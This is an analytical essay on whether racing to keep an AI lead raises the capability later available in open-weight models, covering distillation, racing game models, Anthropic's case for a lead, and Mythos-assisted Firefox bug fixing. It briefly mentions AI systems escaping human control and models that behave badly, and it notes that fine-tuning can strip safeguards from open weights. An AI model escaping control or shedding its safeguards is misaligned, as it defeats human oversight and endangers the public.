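# Whether racing to stay ahead in AI raises the capability that open models later reach

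## Frontier leaders, open-weight followers and the strategy of keeping a lead

The most capable AI models on the market in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish somewhat weaker models as files that anyone can download and keep. Some companies and governments want the most cautious developers to stay ahead, for safety or national security. Critics object that the other developers reach each new level within months, so a cautious developer that pushes ahead also makes the models that anyone can later download more capable.

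The frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached by a given date, including unreleased models. A leader is a company whose models set the frontier. A follower is a developer that reaches a level of capability after a leader has shown it, whether or not the follower copied anything.

### How a frontier model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a network of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is stored as a number, called a weight or parameter. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the file of finished weights, enough chips and some freely available software can run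 the model.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run enormous quantities of text, images and sound through the network. For text, the network learns to predict the next fragment of a word, and after each error the training program shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. The result is a base model, which holds much information about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence published in February, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

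Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and then apply reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes twenty versions of a short program, an automatic test runs them all, and three pass. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like those three more likely, and repeats this over a huge number of tasks. Where no automatic test exists, developers can score attempts using human preferences. They also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

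The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each answer, and less from making models larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives an example. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and it scored 61.2% on the company's private test of long coding tasks, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%. A company's private test of its own product is weak evidence of the size of the gain, but pretraining cannot explain the gain because the two models share a base.

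Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run models. With more of it, a company can do a larger pretraining run, more rounds of reinforcement learning and more experiments to find out which training recipe works. Most of those experiments fail. The company can also serve more customers and let its models work longer on each answer. Better methods can replace some compute. Moonshot, which is short of chips, said in a statement carried by Xinhua that better design had raised its computing efficiency by 250%.

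### Rented access and downloadable weights

When a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI sends a request over the internet, the company runs the model on its servers and returns an answer. Programs can send requests too, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call another. Because the weights stay on the company's servers, it can filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once.

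An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Newspapers often call such models "open source", but in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Most of the strong open-weight models do not meet that definition. Some of their licences set conditions on large businesses, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of the licence terms. A licence also does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

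*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Users can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and one person who does so can share the altered copy with everyone else. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, and later fixes help only users who choose to install them. A company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one. The framework has some credibility because Z.ai, a leading Chinese publisher of open weights, co-wrote it, and because it treats the benefits of release (research access, privacy, less dependence on a few firms) as substantial.

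Tse and colleagues add, however, that the largest open models need so much hardware to run and alter that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* that Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. But this protection weakens over time. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

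Developers can control what an open-weight model is able to do only before they release it. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It is unclear how well this holds up against determined fine-tuning.

### Leaders and followers in December 2026

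Anthropic offers its Claude models only through servers. OpenAI and Google do the same with their strongest GPT and Gemini models, but both have published the weights of weaker models (gpt-oss and Gemma). Some of the strongest systems are not available at all, such as the experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, before the company had released it. Outsiders can seldom test unreleased systems, so published comparisons between leaders and followers nearly always leave them out.

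The main open-weight developers are more numerous. The scores below come from *开放权重模型比较*, a running comparison of open-weight models by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, as of November 2026. They combine nine tests into one index.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
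| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 |

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers, on 23 October. It released the weights about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Followers often release models in this order, and the public can keep a copy only once the weights are out.

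American firms have been returning to open weights. In August Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and announced a plan to open a larger one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo. Lambert (2026), writing in the newsletter and podcast *Interconnects*, puts its score on the Artificial Analysis index at 38, which would place it second only to Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Staying ahead of China is therefore a different aim from staying ahead of open weights, though people often speak of them as one, because a lead over Moonshot does nothing about a model that Amazon gives away.

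In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent hundreds of competing systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

### Distillation and replication

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a follower's model solves 30 out of 100 geometry problems and a leader's model solves 80. The follower's engineers send ten thousand other geometry problems to the leader's model through its ordinary paid service, save the worked solutions, and train their own model to reproduce them. Their model might now solve 60 of the original 100, though they never saw the leader's weights or learned how the leader trained its model. Companies do this openly with their own models. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark,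 according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. The method can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The report also notes that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, because it needs an existing model to learn from. Leaders' terms of service forbid rivals from distilling their models, but the analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison quotes, thinks this is nearly impossible to stop because it is "literally just querying the API".

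Replication is rebuilding a method from papers, hints or just the knowledge that it works. Suppose the leader announces a large gain in geometry from reinforcement learning but gives no details. The follower's engineers write their own problems and answer-checker, then try nineteen training recipes that fail before the twentieth works. Without the announcement, they might have stopped at the fifth and used the chips for something else, but they keep going because they know a solution exists. They use none of the leader's output to train their model. Followers also learn from each other, sometimes from much more than hints. Moonshot, for example, published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with the weights of Kimi K3.

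Outsiders can't easily tell which route a follower took, and one model can draw on both. Followers also make home-grown progress, meaning progress they would make without the leaders' models, methods or example. Nobody can observe this directly, because every follower works in a world that has leaders.

### Time lag and capability gap

People describe the distance between leaders and followers in two ways, and often confuse the two measures. The time lag is the number of months between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on a single date, in points on some scale.

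If a follower is always exactly four months behind a leader, and the leader scores 120 points on 1 June, then the follower's score that day is what the leader scored on 1 February. That score depends on how fast the leader has improved since then.

| | Leader gains 2 points a month | Leader gains 5 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Leader on 1 June | 120 | 120 |
| Follower on 1 June | 112 | 100 |
| Time lag | 4 months | 4 months |
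| Capability gap | 8 points | 20 points |

The lag is the same in both columns, but the gap is two and a half times as large in the second. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. The column with slower progress resembles a real measurement. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability.

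Lambert measures an open model's lag by finding the date when a closed model first scored as high. The result covers only released models and depends on the test. In Amazon's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but trails it by 35.7 to 67.9 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer.

### The strategy and the question it raises

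In the strategy of keeping a lead, a developer that takes the dangers seriously stays ahead of those that are less careful or that publish their weights. It uses the time to test what the new models can do, help others patch the weaknesses those models expose, and shape the rules everyone will later work under.

A company or government can keep a lead in AI by holding followers back, for example by denying them chips or blocking distillation. This leaves the frontier where it is. Leaders can also stay ahead by advancing, and in practice they advance a great deal, which moves the frontier and gives followers a higher target.

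In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September Anthropic's own testers reported results on a hundred tasks that involve breaking into programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while two earlier models, one from each company, never did. Supporters of keeping a lead see the months between April and August as time for defenders to prepare. Critics will ask whether GLM-5.3 would have been that good by August if Anthropic had not reached that level in April.

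The inherited level is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date, which everyone, careful or not, has from then on. If followers owe most of their progress to the leaders, racing to stay ahead raises the inherited level, and the careful developer helps create the danger it wants time to prepare for. If followers would have arrived at about the same time anyway, racing adds little to that danger, and the lead gives the developer real time to prepare. The question is therefore whether the effort to stay ahead raises the inherited level, and if so, by how much and how soon.

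## The objection that each advance is later given away

The ratchet objection is that racing to stay ahead in AI raises the capability that open models later reach, and so defeats the safety purpose of staying ahead. Its strongest form has five premises.

1. A lead lasts only while the leader keeps advancing.
2. The wish to hold the lead makes the frontier move faster than it otherwise would.
3. The level that followers reach depends on where the frontier is. (See *Whether open models would have got this far without the leaders*.)
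4. Followers release what they reach for anyone to use. (See *How far open models trail*.)
5. The danger depends on the level that is freely available, and not only on the gap between leaders and followers. (See *Whether freely available capability does more harm or good*.)

Suppose frontier capability stands at 100 points on 1 January and rises by 2 points a month without racing, or 3 points a month with it. By the end of December, it has reached 124 points without racing or 136 with it. Followers trail by four months and publish everything, so at the end of December the public can download models that match the frontier at the end of August. Those models score 116 points without racing and 124 with it, so racing has raised the capability available to everyone by 8 points.

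The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false. If a lead could survive a halt, the leaders could keep theirs without racing. If they would have gained 3 points a month anyway, the wish to lead has added nothing. If followers would have reached 116 whatever the leaders did, the inherited level is the same with or without racing, and racing has only widened the lead. If followers reach 124 but keep the model on their own servers, the gain goes to a rival company rather than the public. And if only the gap matters, racing looks like a good idea, because the gap in December is 12 points with racing and 8 without.

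Most of the premises can also be partly true. If half of any extra progress at the frontier passes to followers, racing adds 4 points in this example instead of 8. If the wish to lead also causes only half of the extra speed, racing adds only 2. So someone can accept every premise to some degree and still think the effect is too small to matter.

### The commoner complaint that races erode safety

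Much of the criticism of AI racing concerns safety at the leading developers. Critics argue that developers in a hurry skimp on precautions, which makes the first very powerful system more likely to be one that nobody can control. This differs from the objection that each advance is later given away, because it would apply equally if no other developer caught up and nobody released open weights.

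*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

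In the simplest version no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). At that level no team can do better by changing its choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

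The formulas for this version, and for one in which every team knows every capability, give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

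More teams and more enmity between them make disaster likelier, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the best team in the model sets its safety level at its lead over the second-best team divided by the level of enmity, so a team with a close rival takes few precautions. The same formula supports keeping a cautious developer ahead, because a team with a large lead can take more precautions and still win.

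Armstrong and colleagues use the term "ratchet effect" for teams lowering their precautions step by step in response to one another, which is different from the ratchet objection. Their model can't represent that objection because chance sets each team's capability once, independently of the others, and nothing the best team does can raise a rival's. The race also ends with the first success, so there is no later period in which anyone could inherit an advance. To capture the objection, a model would need repeated rounds, in which a follower's capability depends partly on what the leader had reached a few months before, and a danger that grows with the capability of the models anyone can download.

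Later critics questioned whether racing is rational even for a selfish player. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts compared several simple games. In one, a player gives up 1 unit to build AI, which has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If that happens, each player loses 10 units. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. On average, a lone builder loses 1 unit and the other player loses 10. If both build, each loses 6 on average, and if neither does, nobody loses anything. Each player does best by copying the other, so racing makes sense only for someone who expects the other side to race. Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which some of each player's safety work helps the other. A full account of what followers inherit would have to include this helpful spillover too.

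The physicist Max Tegmark made the complaint about the "entente" strategy proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark replied that this virtually guarantees that China will race as well and that both sides will cut corners. He called the result a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds a system it can't control. Tegmark uses a version of the premise that rivalry speeds up the frontier, but the danger he describes comes from whoever finishes first, not from what others can later download.

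In 2026 the target was often Anthropic. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November, object that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They don't mention open models, and some of them would probably deny that open models are the danger. One signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, whose website distributes open-weight models. Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI.

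### Arguments that a lead leaks away

Other writers come closer to the ratchet objection by arguing that a leader's work ends up helping its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the idea of a crash American programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that these same assumptions make the programme extremely dangerous.

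If the advantage would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the data centres before the programme succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be catastrophic, and the very rapid progress that could produce such an advantage also leaves the least time to learn to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people in the United States enormous power over the rest of the country.

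A rival could also steal the research instead of attacking the project. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. An American AI project might therefore do much of its adversaries' research for them and become, in their word, "self-defeating". Stopping the spying would prevent the rival from keeping pace this way, but it would also give the rival a stronger reason to attack.

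They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do best by racing whatever the other did. The figures are invented, but if the real payoffs follow this pattern, the remedy is an agreement under which each side can check that the other is holding back.

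Theft is a version of the ratchet objection in which the advance is passed on without open release. A government that steals a model gains a great deal from the leader's work, but it has strong reason to keep the model secret, so the theft doesn't raise the capability that open models later reach.

Citing other analysts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can distil the leader's model, which requires no spying. They also think theft is likely to remain possible. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means being able to keep out the most capable states. They argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race by convincing them that holding back would mean defeat. These points cover the first three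 premises fairly well. But the paper uses them to show that a decisive lead is hard to get, so racing has less to offer than its supporters think. It does not argue that the public later gains the capabilities that racing produces.

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital describes the missing step without alarm in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It says the West creates frontier capability, some of it passes through Chinese models, and Western companies then build on those models. Sequoia thus accepts that followers depend on the leaders and release what they make, but it wants more of this transfer, through a legal way for American companies to distil the leaders' models at home. Someone who thinks free access to capability is mainly a benefit can accept the whole mechanism and welcome it, so the objection has no force without the fifth premise.

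### Whether a lead needs constant advance

Supporters and critics of racing largely agree on the first premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, those projects could pull ahead. On this view, a lead gives a company time to slow down, but the company can use that time only once.

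The premise seems at first to conflict with the claim that followers depend on the leaders. *America First*, an essay written after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, notes that some people who warn that China will overtake the United States also say that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If the second claim is true, followers might slow down when the leaders do.

The two premises are compatible, however, as the invented example shows. Suppose the leaders stop at 136 points at the end of December, when the followers are at 124 and gaining 3 a month. The followers can still learn from everything the leaders have already shown, so they reach 136 at the end of April, and the lead is gone. They then pass the leaders if they can make progress on their own, or stop at 136 if they depend entirely on the leaders.

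The premise would fail if export controls on chips could hold followers in place. Without that, it is probably the safest of the five.

### Whether the wish to lead speeds up the frontier

The second premise is much harder to test, because AI companies have several other reasons to hurry. The most obvious is money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors who pay that price expect better products whether or not China has any AI companies. AI is also speeding up its own development, and would continue to do so without a foreign rival. Rendall and colleagues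 think the early stages of this feedback loop may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

Strong releases by followers might still have made the leaders go faster. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that his company would bring some releases forward. This is about the most direct evidence available, but it concerns only release dates. Releasing a finished model sooner does not raise the frontier, which already includes that model. It does give followers something to copy sooner, which could shorten their lag and so raise the level they inherit.

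Kimi K3 put more pressure on the leaders. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published with the model in July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which results to publish, so these counts probably overstate the model's strength. Even so, a speaker for the think tank Brookings said the release surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley. A lot of them had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Claude Mythos.

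Businesses were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared, and Axios suggested that having the smartest model might no longer be enough to win. The leaders might advance faster to offer something customers can't get for less elsewhere, or they could slow down because they lose revenue that would have paid for training. Surprise and lost customers show that the leaders had a motive to speed up. Showing that they did would require evidence of a training run or chip purchase that a leader brought forward because of Kimi K3.

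The followers also don't seem to be trying very hard to overtake the leaders. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical machines. In the next few months, another leader is more likely than a follower to take a leader's place.

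A single company has a limited effect on the frontier. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and stopped, the frontier would stand still for at most two months, until OpenAI reached the same level and carried on. Anthropic's work therefore directly advances the frontier by at most two months, plus any indirect effect from making OpenAI and Google hurry. So the objection is weaker against a single cautious company than against a country that urges all its companies to race.

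The wish to lead has a clearer, though indirect, effect in national politics, where it makes it harder to pass laws that would slow the companies down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The Trump administration has since promised to remove what it considers unnecessary regulatory barriers to winning.

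In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. But Amodei would let companies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If he means this, he rules out a longer slowdown because he fears losing that lead. Karpf grants that the concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. If Karpf is right, Anthropic would move at nearly the same speed even without Chinese competitors.

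Both may be partly right. Competition for customers and investors would keep frontier AI advancing quickly even if no one wanted to stay ahead of China or of open models. Wanting to stay ahead seems to add a reason not to slow down. The more willing companies and governments would otherwise be to slow down, the more that reason matters.

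## The case for keeping the lead

Those who want cautious developers to stay ahead give two main reasons. The first is that a lead gives defenders time to prepare before open models catch up. The second is that if cautious developers slowed down, less cautious ones would take the lead. Anthropic has set out both arguments at length. It sells frontier models, so it stands to gain if governments accept these arguments.

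### What a longer lead would buy

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on US-China competition, describes two ways the world might look in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. If an American company then released a model that improved on earlier ones as much as Claude Mythos did in April 2026, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Their developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models. The Chinese government has also adopted AI faster than the democracies have, including in its hacking operations.

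Anthropic expects that the longer lead would let security teams use the best models to repair software before attackers had anything as good, and would give democracies time to set the rules for AI. It also expects companies to feel less pressure to skip safety tests. Anthropic argues that in a "neck-and-neck" race, companies rush to release new models and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

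This last point fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the best team takes as much care as its lead over the second-best team allows. But in that model, the second-best team's country makes no difference. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, several American companies share the frontier. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a two-year lead over China does little to relieve the pressure on either company, unless they agree to slow down together or the law makes them.

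Anthropic also thinks China will engage more seriously on safety if it is well behind. In a June speech, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in front (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue in which they can exchange methods for testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. Neither promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In May Anthropic had said the American lead was "at least several months", so starting talks evidently did not require a lead of a year or more. It is unknown whether a lead that long would produce stronger commitments.

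To lengthen the lead, Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures requires American companies to build more capable models faster. But Anthropic's paper also welcomes what it calls a period of great acceleration, and describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

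### Which danger the lead is for

In July, after reports that American officials might ban businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei opposing a ban. Amodei wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good, and that a ban on business use would do nothing to stop criminals or terrorists.

Amodei also ranked the dangers, putting first the risk that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it for permanent military superiority or repression. He called it "irrelevant" to this danger whether such a government publishes the weights, and said the worst model might be one that it trains in secret for its army. He ranked second the risk that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves behave badly. Open weights matter to this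 second danger because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

This ranking weakens the ratchet objection as a criticism of Anthropic. Military superiority depends mostly on the gap between the two sides, so someone who fears it most could accept that racing raises the capability of open models and still want to race. The objection applies fully only to the second danger, for which Amodei proposes a separate measure, mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

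### A head start for Firefox

The web browser Firefox is the best documented example of defenders using a lead. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to about 50 partners, most of them organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme, that no developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

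Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already built a system for finding security bugs with AI. The system gives a model one file of Firefox's code, tells it the file contains a bug, and asks it to write a test that triggers the bug. If the test doesn't trigger one, the system discards the report, which removes the false alarms that had made Mozilla's earlier attempts impractical. Engineers then check the remaining reports for duplicates and write the fixes.

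Using an AI system that included Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150, which it released in April, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classifies 180 of the bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. The bugs that Mozilla's AI system found included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to break into Firefox, and Mozilla generally doesn't build working attacks to test which ones are exploitable.

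Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its breakdown implies that Mythos found about 308 of them and other AI models about 37. But Mythos wasn't the only reason for the increase. Mozilla says that its techniques for directing models had improved a great deal, and it had found many serious bugs with models that anyone could buy. Some of this head start would therefore have been available without a restricted release.

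The open-weight GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in Anthropic's test of breaking into programs, was released in August. Firefox's developers could therefore use this level of ability for about four months before people relying on open models could. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap on its own hacking tests, where the best open model in June trailed closed ones by four to seven months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports the institute's conclusion as a warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare".

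Many other projects have used the window less well. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, did fix a flaw Mythos found that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. But of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May, only 75 had been fixed. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Counting bugs of every severity, Anthropic's public list showed 97 fixes on that date (Openwall, 2026). About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202. Anthropic says its list misses some fixes, and it had expected many more to arrive after May. The security expert Bruce Schneier remained suspicious of the low numbers and of how much Anthropic was keeping back, and he summed up the company's answer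 as "trust us" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

A lead is therefore most useful when defenders can act before it runs out. Mozilla had more than 100 people contributing code and could ship the result to users itself. A few months would achieve much less in biology. Amodei warned in his July statement that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. By that estimate, even the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario could be too short.

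The Firefox case also answers only part of the ratchet objection. It shows that defenders were better off getting this ability before attackers than at the same time, but not whether GLM-5.3 would have been as strong without Mythos. Either way, the bugs were real and some were decades old, so fixing them also protects users from human hackers and from any AI developed without Anthropic's help. Whether defenders gained overall depends on how much sooner attackers got their tools because of Mythos, which nobody has measured.

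### The claim that slowing hands the frontier to others

The second argument became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected any moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He had already said on television that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Johnson objected to forcing companies to slow down, but said that those that want to should do so.

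Bessent put the stakes higher, saying in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". President Trump similarly said "whoever wins AI wins", as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026).

The commentator Elliot Leavy made the most direct attack on the slowdown proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). He thinks a country can win either by publishing the open model on which everyone else builds or by reaching superintelligence first. In his view, Amodei's plan threatens both, since inspections and the power to recall a model don't fit with open weights, and slower progress would delay superintelligence. He therefore sees China's lead in open models as a reason for America to release more of them. Bessent has also asked for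 more American open models, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Releasing more open models is a different strategy from keeping dangerous abilities behind safeguards, though both are called staying ahead.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But he opposed a waiver of competition law that would let them do it together, which he said would help them "form a cartel". Without permission of that kind, each company has to worry that the other will carry on. Because they are each other's nearest rivals, this makes it harder for them to use a lead over China for safety.

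One argument for keeping the lead is that if only the careful companies slow down, the others will catch up after some months and then pass them. The most capable AI in the world would then belong to companies that take fewer precautions. Amodei takes this risk seriously. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, he called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in the September proposal.

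People seldom defend the third step, that followers could lead if they had no one to follow. Anthropic's own statements cast doubt on it in China's case. In the May paper, the company says that Chinese developers have stayed close through distillation and smuggled or rented chips, and that they "simply do not have sufficient domestic compute to compete". In July, Amodei wrote that distillation cannot give China AI equal or superior to America's, and that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

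If this is right and the chip controls hold, China could catch up with a leader that had stopped but would struggle to overtake it. Anthropic can reply that the controls don't hold now. Its second scenario depends on leaks in the controls, and slowing down is more dangerous in that scenario. So the better the chip controls work, the less reason a leader has to fear slowing down.

The step is much easier to defend when the rivals are other American companies, since OpenAI or Google would soon overtake Anthropic if it slowed down alone. Whether that would be worse for safety depends on how careful those companies are, and comparing the United States with China can't settle that.

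### Whether the other developers are less cautious

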